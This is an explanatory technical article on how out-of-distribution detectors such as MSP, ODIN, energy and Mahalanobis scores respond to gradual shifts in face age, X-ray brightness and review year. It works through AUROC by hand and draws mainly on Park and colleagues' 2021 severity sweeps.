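# How out-of-distribution detectors respond to gradual shifts in brightness, age and year

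## What out-of-distribution detectors do and what AUROC measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled training examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score for how unlike those examples it looks. Whoever runs the classifier can then choose a threshold and hold back the inputs that score above it.

Most tests of such detectors use abrupt changes, such as giving pictures of house numbers to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Changes in ordinary use are often slower. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a diagnosis classifier trained on clinical text from 2021. As writing styles change and new terms come in, each year's notes differ a little more from the training notes, and accuracy can slip for a long time before anyone notices.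 The classifier's own probabilities give little warning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

A flag is most useful where somebody can act on it. If a hospital's X-ray images come out too bright, a technician can reset the machine so that the classifier again receives images like those it was trained on. The alternative is to build a classifier that still works after the change, which is the aim of research on domain generalization. Park and colleagues think this can be the better choice where nobody controls the inputs and mistakes do little harm, as with an online image classifier. A flag doesn't mean that the classifier has made a mistake, since it may still label a somewhat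 brighter X-ray correctly.

### Attribute shift, semantic shift and severity

In-distribution data are data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose that some attribute $A$ of those data, say the age of the person in a photograph, has the value $a$. Park and colleagues write the data after a shift of size $\delta$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_S^{A=a+\delta}$$

and require that the set of class labels stay the same. In their benchmark of face photographs the training value is 26 years, so $\delta=-10$ gives the faces of 16-year-olds, and the classifier's two classes, male and female, still apply. This is an attribute shift. Its severity is the distance of the attribute from its training value, and a severity sweep repeats one test at a series of severities. Severity comes in the attribute's own units. Ten years of a person's age and a doubling of brightness have no common scale,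 so the steepness of a curve in one sweep can't be set against the steepness in another.

Attribute shift is one kind of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose training pictures showed dogs on grass and which is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, such as a fox given to a classifier of cats and dogs, which has no correct label to choose.

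Tamang and colleagues define covariate shift more strictly: the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the relation of label to input, $P(Y\mid X)$, does not. An attribute shift requires only that the list of classes stay the same. Over ten years of book reviews, for example, a phrase that once marked praise might come to mark sarcasm. The classes would still be positive and negative, but their relation to the words would have changed. Shifts in real attributes probably change both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ somewhat.

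Researchers have tended to evaluate the two kinds of shift differently. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice. For inputs that keep their labels, evaluators check whether the classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy, and for unseen classes they measure how well a score separates new inputs from old ones. A severity sweep of an OOD detector measures this separation for inputs that keep their labels. Most detectors in such sweeps were therefore designed with unseen classes in mind.

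### How the detectors compute a score

A neural network classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features, and then turns the features into one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Confidence-based detectors use the logits or softmax values, and distance-based detectors use the features.

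Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the simplest detector and the oldest in common use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper on it with the very name "out-of-distribution detection". The score is the probability of the winning class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.976, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.665. A low value suggests an unusual input. As the noise experiment shows, an MSP is a poor guide on its own, because the exponential turns modest gaps between logits into probabilities near 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on the weaker claim that in-distribution inputs tend to get higher values than others, even when both values are high.

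ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adds two steps to MSP. One is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$, often as large as 1,000, before applying the softmax:

$$S(x;T)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, but the resulting score is better at separating in-distribution images from others. Liang and colleagues expanded the formula for large $T$ and found that the score varies roughly as $(U_1-U_2/2T)/T$, where $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. In-distribution images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which helps to separate them, but also a larger $U_2$, which has the opposite effect. Raising $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term. The improvement in separation levels off above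 a temperature of about 100.

With only two classes there is only one gap, so temperature cannot change which of two inputs scores higher. All three of the classifiers in Park and colleagues' benchmark have two classes. In exact arithmetic, then, any difference between ODIN and MSP on that benchmark has to come from ODIN's other step, a small change to the input:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(-\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\right)$$

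The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the score. ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction and scores the altered image. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues observed that in-distribution images tend to have larger gradients than outliers with the same initial score, so the change raises their scores more and separates them from those outliers. The separation deteriorates if $\varepsilon$ is too large.

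The energy score uses the denominator of the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

and treat higher energy as the sign of an unusual input. At $T=1$ the logarithm of MSP equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit, which means that MSP discards the overall height of the logits and energy keeps it. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 and logits of 9, 5 and 4 have the same MSP, but their energies are about −5.0 and −9.0. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort: an ordinary photograph and a picture of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

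Sources disagree on whether OOD inputs get higher or lower energy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the same formula but says that OOD inputs usually get *lower* energy. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' definition, which *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) follows. Park and colleagues found that the energy score performed much like MSP under attribute shift. The extra information in the score seems to have made little difference, so it makes sense to group it with the confidence-based detectors.

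The Mahalanobis detector ignores the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of a new input, the score is

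$$M(x)=\max_c\,-(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A step of 2 along the first adds $4/4=1$ to the squared distance, while the same step along the second adds $4/0.25=16$. A small change can therefore make an input look unusual if it is in a direction along which training examples hardly differ.

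Two more distance-based scores appear in later comparisons. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) presents the Gram-matrix detector, which measures how far the correlations between a network's feature channels fall outside the range seen in training examples of the predicted class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) presents the nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the distance from an input's features to the $k$-th closest features in the training set.

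Published results for ODIN and Mahalanobis are often better than one should expect in a severity sweep. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. In their main results, Lee and colleagues also used sample outliers to weight the network's layers, though they tried artificial substitutes too. No such samples are available when the drift is unknown in advance. Park and colleagues therefore fixed $T$ at 1,000 and ran versions of both detectors that need no outliers for tuning. For their main comparison, they used the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer only.

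The two families can score the same input in opposite ways. In a simple case, the features of two classes form two clouds of points with a boundary between them. An input that lands between the clouds gets low confidence, even though it may be quite close to both. If an input moves straight away from the boundary, past the far edge of one cloud, the difference between the logits keeps growing, so confidence rises towards 100% even as the input gets farther from the training data. Which detector works on a given attribute depends on where the shift moves the features, which is hard to predict.

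### AUROC by hand

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unusual inputs that a detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for medical tests in 1982: it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For an OOD detector with score $s$, where higher means more unusual,

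$$\text{AUROC}=100\times P\left(s(x_{\text{shifted}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\right)$$

with ties counting one half.

Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three shifted inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Pairing each shifted input with each in-distribution input gives nine pairs. The shifted input at 0.3 scores higher than one in-distribution input, the one at 0.5 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.7 scores higher than all three. The shifted input therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 66.7%.

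AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 66.7 if the 0.7 were 70. This explains how MSP could do well on random noise despite the misplaced confidence. Real digits mostly got even higher probabilities, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 90. For the same reason, once every shifted input in a severity sweep scores higher than every in-distribution one, the AUROC is 100 and further changes in the attribute no longer affect it.

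Random scores would give an AUROC of 50. A value below 50 means that the detector tends to score shifted inputs as more ordinary than in-distribution inputs. A point or two below may be sampling error, but a clear shortfall is a finding. One possible cause, shown in the cloud picture, is that shifted inputs move away from the boundary. The classifier then becomes more confident about them, so MSP ranks them as especially safe. Another possible cause is a sign error, since reversing a score turns an AUROC of 30 into one of 70. Nobody should reverse a detector after the fact to improve a bad result, because an operator who has not yet seen the shift can't know that the reversal is needed.

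Most of the OOD papers call in-distribution inputs the positive class, the opposite of what is usual in medicine. Swapping the labels doesn't change the AUROC, provided the score also changes sign. Under this convention, the other common measure, the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), is the share of shifted inputs the detector catches when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Some papers give the complement, the false positive rate at 95% TPR. Liang and colleagues report that ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image datasets, which means the share of outliers caught rose from 65.3% to 95.7%.

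Chance level is 5 for TNR at 95% TPR, compared with 50 for AUROC, and TNR stays low for longer as a shift grows. If in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution and a shift moves the whole curve up by $d$ standard deviations without changing its width, the AUROC is $100\times\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ and the TNR at 95% TPR is $100\times\Phi(d-1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

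| Rise in average score (standard deviations) | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 13 |
| 1 | 76 | 26 |
| 2 | 92 | 64 |
| 3 | 98 | 91 |

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and tested it with pictures of scenes. MSP had an AUROC of 75.8 and caught 18.8% of the outliers when one in twenty ordinary inputs raised a false alarm. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 98.2 and caught 90.9% at the same false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUROC in the seventies misses most outliers at that rate, even though the score can sound respectable.

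### Two questions behind the word "degradation"

Papers on shift speak of a detector's performance "degrading" in two situations that have almost opposite curves.

Shift detection is the task of flagging the shifted inputs themselves. Here the AUROC measures how well a detector separates inputs at the training value of the attribute from inputs at some other value. At zero severity both groups have the training value, so the AUROC has to be about 50, and a figure near 50 at small severities does not mean the detector has failed. If the detector responds to the attribute, its AUROC should rise as severity grows. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a rough version of this test in 2016, with two levels of shift. They trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and gave it other kinds of text. MSP reached an AUROC of 61 on words from weblogs, which are fairly close to newspaper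 prose, and 80 on words from tweets.

Anomaly detection under drift is the task of telling anomalies, or new classes, from ordinary inputs when the ordinary inputs have shifted. For example, a monitor may look for attacks on a computer network while the legitimate traffic changes from year to year. The AUROC then measures how well the monitor separates attacks from legitimate traffic. For a good monitor, it starts high and may fall as the drift continues.

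The same sensitivity to drift can raise a detector's AUROC for the shift and lower its AUROC for anomalies. Suppose a detector scores ordinary inputs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and anomalies at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives an AUROC of 100 for anomalies. Some years later, the ordinary inputs have drifted and score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, while the anomalies score as before. The AUROC for the shift has risen from 50 to 100, because every drifted input now scores higher than every original one, but the AUROC for anomalies has fallen from 100 to 66.7. A detector that didn't respond to the drift would have stayed at 50 for the shift and 100 for anomalies. Whether a detector should respond to an attribute depends on what the operator wants flagged.

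The same papers also use AUROC to measure how well a score picks out the classifier's own mistakes. Using MSP and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 93 for separating right answers from wrong ones and 95 for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes. AUROC can also measure how well a classifier does its main task, as in the medical tests for which Hanley and McNeil explained it. Suppose a study of brighter X-rays reports that AUROC fell from 90 to 80. If that AUROC measures how well the classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones, the diagnoses have got worse, but the result doesn't show whether a detector would have flagged the change in brightness.

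## Age in face photographs

In 2021 Park and colleagues proposed detecting attribute shifts as a separate task and built three severity sweeps to test existing detectors. The sweeps vary the year of book reviews, the brightness of hand X-rays and the age of people in face photographs. In the age sweep, one detector worked fairly well and another hardly worked at all, although both were tested on the same network and photographs.

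The faces come from UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The 1,282 faces aged 26 were the in-distribution data. Younger faces made up 15 shifted groups, from age 25 down to age 1. Where an age had fewer than 200 photographs, Park and colleagues merged it with neighbouring ages until the group had 200.

Park and colleagues trained a classifier to label each face male or female. They started with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that was small by 2021 standards and had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They added a layer of 128 features and an output layer with two logits, then trained the network only on faces of 26-year-olds. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results. The classifier correctly labeled 94.6% of test faces of 26-year-olds.

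The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each age group from the 26-year-olds. The last column is for a network trained with a modified method, discussed below.

| Age | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis after modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| 23 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| 21 | 53.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 55.3 |
| 17–18 | 62.4 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
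| 15–16 | 69.4 | 60.1 | 59.9 | 70.7 |
| 12–14 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 57.7 | 75.3 |
| 7–8 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 53.3 | 82.1 |
| 3–4 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 56.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 90.7 | 51.2 | 90.3 |

With ordinary training, every detector scores near 50 from age 25 to age 21. MSP's score then rises quickly through the teenage years, but gains less than five points between ages 12–14 and age 1. ODIN's score rises more slowly at first, passes MSP's at ages 7–8 and is ten points higher at age 1. With two classes, this difference must come from ODIN's small change to the pixels. The energy score stays within one point of MSP at every age. The Mahalanobis detector never scores above 60 and is back at 51.2 by age 1. The Gram-matrix detector using only the last hidden layer does about as badly, with 52.9 at age 1.

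The detectors look worse at a fixed false-alarm rate. When one in twenty 26-year-olds raises a false alarm, ODIN catches 47.5% of the one-year-olds, MSP 12.7% and Mahalanobis 4.9%, which is chance level. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, MSP's AUROC of 80.7 would correspond to a catch rate of about 34%, well above its actual rate. One likely reason for the gap is that MSP can't go below 0.5 with two classes. The classifier's confidence is probably already close to 0.5 on the 26-year-olds it is least sure about, so a threshold that lets 95% of them pass must also be close to 0.5. Most infants get lower confidence than most adults, but not low enough to fall below that threshold.

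### The flat start of the curves

The differences in AUROC between ages 25 and 21 are weak evidence about the effect of age. Each shifted group has about 200 photographs, so even if a detector's scores were unrelated to age, its AUROCs would scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of at least two points, however many 26-year-olds the group was compared with. The spread over five seeds probably misses most of this scatter, because each retrained network is tested on the same groups of faces. The AUROCs of MSP, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis all rise at age 24 and fall again at age 23, as one would expect from such scatter. These changes seem to come from the particular photographs in those groups and are unlikely to be due to age.

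The age labels are also rough. AICIP, the group that distributes UTKFace, says that an algorithm called DEX estimated the ages and a human annotator then checked them. Estimating age from a photograph is hard even for recent systems. Ren (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, compared 34 models on eight collections, including UTKFace, and the best was off by 4.32 years on average. Many of the "26-year-olds" may really be 24 or 29, so the groups labelled 25 and 26 must overlap heavily in true age, and an AUROC near 50 is about right for a one-year shift. The failures at 17–18 are more informative, because those faces differ from the training set by eight or nine years and the best AUROC is still 62.4.

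### Why the distance did not grow

Park and colleagues projected the features from the classifier's last hidden layer onto two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The 26-year-olds formed two clusters, one for each gender. As age decreased, the faces moved towards the space between the clusters, where the decision boundary runs, and the classifier became less confident. Most of the younger faces still overlapped with the clusters.

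This would explain both results, because MSP and ODIN respond to the fall in confidence, while a face between the clusters cannot get much farther from the *nearest* class mean. Park and colleagues suspect that the lack of a wide gap between the classes comes from the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss. This loss penalizes the network for giving the correct label a low probability, and it can become small without such a gap.

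The number of features probably matters too. Suppose the 128 features are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class means are 4 apart along one of them, the gender feature. An ordinary face then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 128 from its class mean, with a standard deviation of 16. A face halfway between the means on the gender feature is 2 from each, so that feature adds 4 to its squared distance, compared with an average of 1 for an ordinary face. This raises the total to about 131, and an increase of 3 against a standard deviation of 16 gives an AUROC of roughly 55. MSP would do far better on the same face because it depends on the face's position relative to the class boundary, which the other 127 features don't affect.

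If the means were 20 apart instead, the halfway face would be 10 from each, the gender feature would contribute 100, and the AUROC would be close to 100.

### A training loss with more room between the classes

Park and colleagues tried to create this room by adding three terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+2\lambda_1\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{D}}+\frac{\lambda_2}{\bar v}+2\lambda_3\,\bar r$$

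Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D$ the number of features, $\bar d$ the average distance between the mean feature vectors of two classes, $\bar v$ the average variance of a feature, and $\bar r$ the average squared correlation between two features.

The $\lambda_1$ term measures the distance between class means. Training minimizes the loss, so $\lambda_1$ has to be negative for the means to move apart. The paper's appendix lists it as 0.1, which must be its absolute value. The $\lambda_2$ term gets smaller as the features vary more, so it penalizes squeezing all faces into a small region. The $\lambda_3$ term penalizes correlation. Without it, the network could keep the variance term small by copying one useful feature 128 times.

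The distance term needs the other two because a network can push two means apart simply by concentrating its features in the direction that joins them. Park and colleagues checked for this using a singular value decomposition, which breaks the features of all faces into separate directions and gives a size for each. After ordinary training, the two largest sizes added up to 617 and the rest to 786. With the distance term alone, the two largest added up to 4,482 and the rest to 372, so the share of the top two directions rose from 44% to 92%. Any sign of youth in the remaining directions became much fainter by comparison. Park and colleagues compare this to a classifier that sorts apples from bananas by colour alone, which can't tell that a fire engine is neither.

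With all three terms, the two largest sizes added up to 2,961 and the rest to 513. The Mahalanobis AUROC at age 1 rose from 51.2 with ordinary training to 90.3. The distance term alone gave 58.1, with a standard deviation of 10.2 over the seeds, and the variance and correlation terms together gave 55.6, so the gain comes from combining all three. Accuracy on 26-year-olds fell from 94.6% to 94.1%, which is within the spread over seeds.

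The singular values don't fully explain the improvement. Those outside the top two came to 513 after the full modification, less than the 786 after ordinary training, where the detector failed. They also depend on the overall scale of the features. If a network multiplied every feature by ten and its output layer compensated, the distance and variance terms would both fall while all Mahalanobis distances stayed the same. A wider gap relative to the scatter within each class helps the detector, but Park and colleagues didn't report that ratio.

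The method can be tuned without shifted faces, so an operator could use it without knowing which way the data will drift. Park and colleagues fixed the size of $\lambda_1$ and tried a grid of values for the other two weights. They preferred the pair with the lowest harmonic mean of the variance and correlation terms on the training data, provided that the smaller singular values were higher than with the distance term alone and accuracy didn't fall much.

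The modified training did not help detect the smallest shift, with an AUROC of 50.1 at age 25. Its average over ages 25 to 21 is 53.6, compared with 49.8 for ordinary training. Using the variance and correlation terms without the distance term did slightly better in this range, averaging 57.4, but the AUROC is already 56.8 at a one-year difference and shows no clear trend until the late teens. Because the labels are rough and the groups are small, this result is not enough to establish sensitivity to age.

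The modified detector also does not beat the older ones at every age. ODIN matches it at age 1, and MSP is about level with it among teenagers. At the fixed false-alarm rate, the modified detector catches 46.0% of the one-year-olds on average, but the standard deviation over the seeds is 15.6 points, so a single trained network might give a much better or much worse detector than the average suggests. The main argument for the modified detector comes from the other two sweeps. A confidence-based detector is enough for faces but does worse than chance on book reviews, while the modified Mahalanobis detector works on both.

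### How well the explanation holds up

A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about a 128-dimensional space. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which faces vary most, so the plot would not show a direction in which adults hardly vary but infants stand out. The Mahalanobis score is better evidence because it uses every direction and gives the most weight to those in which the training faces vary least. Its AUROC of 51.2 suggests that infants were no farther out than adults in any way the detector could use.

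A covariance matrix for 128 features has 8,256 separate entries, and the detector had to estimate them from no more than 1,282 faces. Errors in the estimate might have kept it from using a real difference. They can't fully explain its result, though, because the modified network learned from the same faces and scored 90.3.

When Park and colleagues let the Gram-matrix detector use all layers of the ordinary network, its AUROC at age 1 rose from 52.9 to 80.3, and the Mahalanobis detector's rose from 51.2 to 65.8. The earlier layers evidently responded to something unusual in an infant's face, and most of the difference had disappeared by the last hidden layer. SSD+, which applies a Mahalanobis distance to features learned by comparing altered copies of images, reached 79.7. Distance-based detection can therefore pick up the change in age if it uses suitable features, but a gender classifier's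 final features are a poor choice.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It studies classifiers whose training images all come from one visual setting, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. A property that is the same in every class doesn't help to sort the images, so cross-entropy loss does nothing to preserve it. The features then shrink towards the few directions that separate the classes. With two classes, the class means differ along only one line. In six of the paper's eight datasets, the effective number of directions was about equal to the number of classes. Yang and colleagues prove that distance-based and confidence-based scores both lose sensitivity to the shift when ordinary and unusual inputs have almost nothing outside those directions and look alike within them.

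None of Yang and colleagues' datasets contained faces, but the face sweep is an extreme example of the condition they describe. Every training face is supposed to be 26, so age can't help the network tell men from women. Training on a single age makes the shift simple to define, since even a 25-year-old counts as shifted, but it may also have made the Mahalanobis detector look worse than it would on a more ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues found much less shrinkage in the two datasets whose classes were the most visually varied, pictures of rocks and of rubbish. A gender classifier trained on adults of all ages, which Park and colleagues did not try, might likewise keep more of the information that distinguishes children from adults.

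The gender task also affects how to interpret the success of MSP and ODIN. A one-year-old's gender is hard to tell from a face, and the drop in confidence probably reflects mostly that difficulty. A blurred adult face could produce the same drop. The sweep runs only towards younger faces. A 70-year-old is much farther in age from the training data than a one-year-old, but their gender is usually easy to see, so the confidence-based curves might stay nearly flat for older faces. Because Park and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy only at age 26, readers cannot tell how many of the flagged children it misclassified.

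A network trained to estimate age may not be a better source of features, because this training doesn't guarantee that it will place unseen ages correctly. In *Toward Ethical Facial Age Estimation*, Petrucci, Ribeiro and Avila (2026) trained nine age-estimation methods on people aged 18 to 59, to avoid training on children's photographs, and then tested them on children from six collections, including UTKFace. Performance on unseen ages was 46.4% worse on average than with the supervised baseline. The estimates stayed close to the nearest ages in the training range, so children tended to be classed as young adults. These errors are in the final estimate, and a detector that uses the features directly might still detect a difference.

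The kind of photograph may also change with age along the sweep. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), the UTKFace paper, used 10,670 faces for training. About 3,000 came from two existing collections in which nobody is younger than 16. The rest, including all the younger children, came from a web crawl. If UTKFace had the same mixture, part of the rise below 16 could be a response to a different kind of photograph. AICIP describes all the images in UTKFace as collected from the internet, which makes this less likely, but people may still take and post pictures of babies differently from pictures of adults.

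### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this sweep with a current network. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by four researchers, three of whom worked on the 2021 study, tests the X-rays again but not the faces. *IT3* (2024) treats UTKFace as a graded shift, training a model on ages 20 to 60 and testing it on younger and older people, but it measures the error in predicted age, not detection.

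*Developmental Geometry in Facial Embeddings* (Pattnayak, 2026) is the closest substitute. It examines how UTKFace photographs are arranged in the features of CLIP, a much larger network trained on images paired with captions. Pattnayak left the network frozen, so no gender task had reshaped its features. The younger the age group, the farther its average position is from that of adults aged 18 to 40. The distance is 0.283 for ages 13 to 17, 0.372 for 6 to 12 and 0.436 for 0 to 5. The ten nearest neighbours of each photograph show a similar pattern. For the youngest group, 92.6% of the neighbours belong to the same group and only 0.6% are adults aged 18 to 40. For teenagers, 31.5% are other teenagers and 33.4% are adults aged 18 to 40. In three other networks of the same type, 91% to 93% of young children's neighbours came from their own group.

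A nearest-neighbour detector that used these features and a reference set of adult faces would probably separate small children from adults well and teenagers poorly. Distance would then increase with the shift, which it did not do in the last layer of the ResNet18. This remains a guess until somebody computes the AUROC, because average positions don't measure how widely the adult faces scatter. The relatively small number of teenagers in UTKFace also affects their figures, because they have fewer chances to be each other's neighbours. The reference group spans 23 years, which is a much looser standard than the single year of the original sweep.

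A larger network alone may not be enough. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz tested versions of the Mahalanobis detector on many large pretrained networks and found that performance varied widely with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning method. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a large image network that had learned without labels, to classify images from a single setting. As training went on, the effective number of directions fell and detection got worse overall.

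A frozen DINOv2 had the opposite drawback. At a threshold that let 95% of ordinary inputs pass, it missed about 1% of images from other settings but 81% of images of unseen classes within the same setting. Children's faces share a setting with adult faces, though they are not a new class for a gender classifier, so a frozen network might find the early part of the age sweep about as hard as the ResNet18 did. Yang and colleagues got better results by training a smaller network to classify images while also imitating the part of DINOv2's features unrelated to the classes. On a 50-layer network with the Mahalanobis detector, this cut the share of missed images from other settings by 11.6 percentage points on average. The variance and correlation terms from 2021 had a similar aim, but here DINOv2 supplies the directions worth keeping.

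## Year of writing in book reviews and other text

MSP and ODIN could detect younger faces because the gender classifier was less confident on them. In the same study, Park and colleagues also tested book reviews from different years, and the review classifier became more confident as the reviews got newer. MSP's score fell well below 50, and the Mahalanobis detector, which had failed on faces, worked best.

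### Amazon reviews from 2005 to 2014

Park and colleagues took book reviews from a public collection of Amazon product reviews and grouped them by year. The in-distribution data were 24,000 reviews from 2005. The shifted data were 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews from each year from 2006 to 2014. Because this balance is the same in every later year, a change in the share of positive reviews can't explain the differences between those years.

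The classifier, a Transformer with only four layers, labelled each review as positive or negative. After training on reviews from 2005, it correctly labelled 85.3% of test reviews from that year. The table gives the AUROC for telling each later year's reviews from those of 2005, averaged over five training runs.

| Year | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
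| 2007 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| 2008 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| 2009 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| 2010 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| 2011 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 55.6 |
| 2012 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 63.3 |
| 2013 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 75.5 |
| 2014 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 76.8 |

ODIN also drops below 50, but not as far, reaching 43.0 in 2013. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of reviews from 2005, the Mahalanobis detector flags 25.8% of the reviews from 2014. MSP flags 3.8%, less than the 5% expected from flagging reviews at random.

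Two changes that helped the Mahalanobis detector with faces did little here. Using all layers of the network gave an AUROC of 76.5 on 2014 reviews, and the modified training loss gave 76.7. The modified loss raised the catch rate on 2014 reviews to 30.2%, while accuracy on 2005 reviews fell to 84.0%. This loss widens the space between the classes, but the later reviews were not moving into that space.

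### Why confidence rose

In the network's last hidden layer, the later reviews moved away from both the 2005 reviews and the decision boundary, which made the network's predictions on them more confident.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the text. They found that reviews got shorter over the years. They also trained a separate sentiment model on word counts and, from the 100 words that most influenced its predictions, picked out the important ones by hand. These words made up a growing share of the average review.

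Suppose a review from 2005 has 200 words, ten of which express an opinion, and a review from 2014 has 30 words, six of which do. Opinion words make up 5% of the older review and 20% of the newer one. The rest of the older review may retell the plot or mention a weakness in a book that the reviewer liked. The newer review has less text that could lead the classifier to the wrong verdict.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two trends that happened together. Park and colleagues did not compare reviews of equal length from different years, a comparison that would show how much of the effect comes from length. Length might also account for part of the Mahalanobis detector's success.

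The extra confidence may be justified. If short, emphatic reviews are easier to label, the classifier could be more accurate on reviews from 2014 than on reviews from 2005. Park and colleagues report its accuracy only for 2005, but an experiment with different kinds of writing suggests that this can happen. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each classifier on one of five genres, such as fiction or government documents, and tested MSP on the other four.

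In seven of the twenty pairings, the classifier was more accurate on the new genre than on the one it was trained on, and MSP scored below 50 in six of them. In the other thirteen, MSP scored below 50 only once, at 49.9. The lowest score, 45.3, came from a classifier trained on the magazine *Slate* and tested on government documents, where its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.8%. MSP seems to have responded to how hard the text was to classify, regardless of whether it was new. That could be acceptable for catching mistakes, but not for detecting that the writing has changed.

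Reversing MSP's score would raise its AUROC for 2013 from 38.2 to 61.8, still well below the Mahalanobis detector's 75.5. But nothing in the 2005 reviews showed that a reversal would be needed, and the same reversal would lower MSP's AUROC for one-year-old faces from 80.7 to 19.3. Reversing the score makes sense only for someone who knows about the change in advance, such as the operator of a website that is about to impose a word limit on reviews.

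An operator without that knowledge could flag both unusually low and unusually high confidence, but would have to split the false alarms between the two. If MSP's scores followed two normal curves of equal width, this rule would catch about 7% of the 2013 reviews at a 5% false-alarm rate, while flagging only high confidence would catch about 11%.

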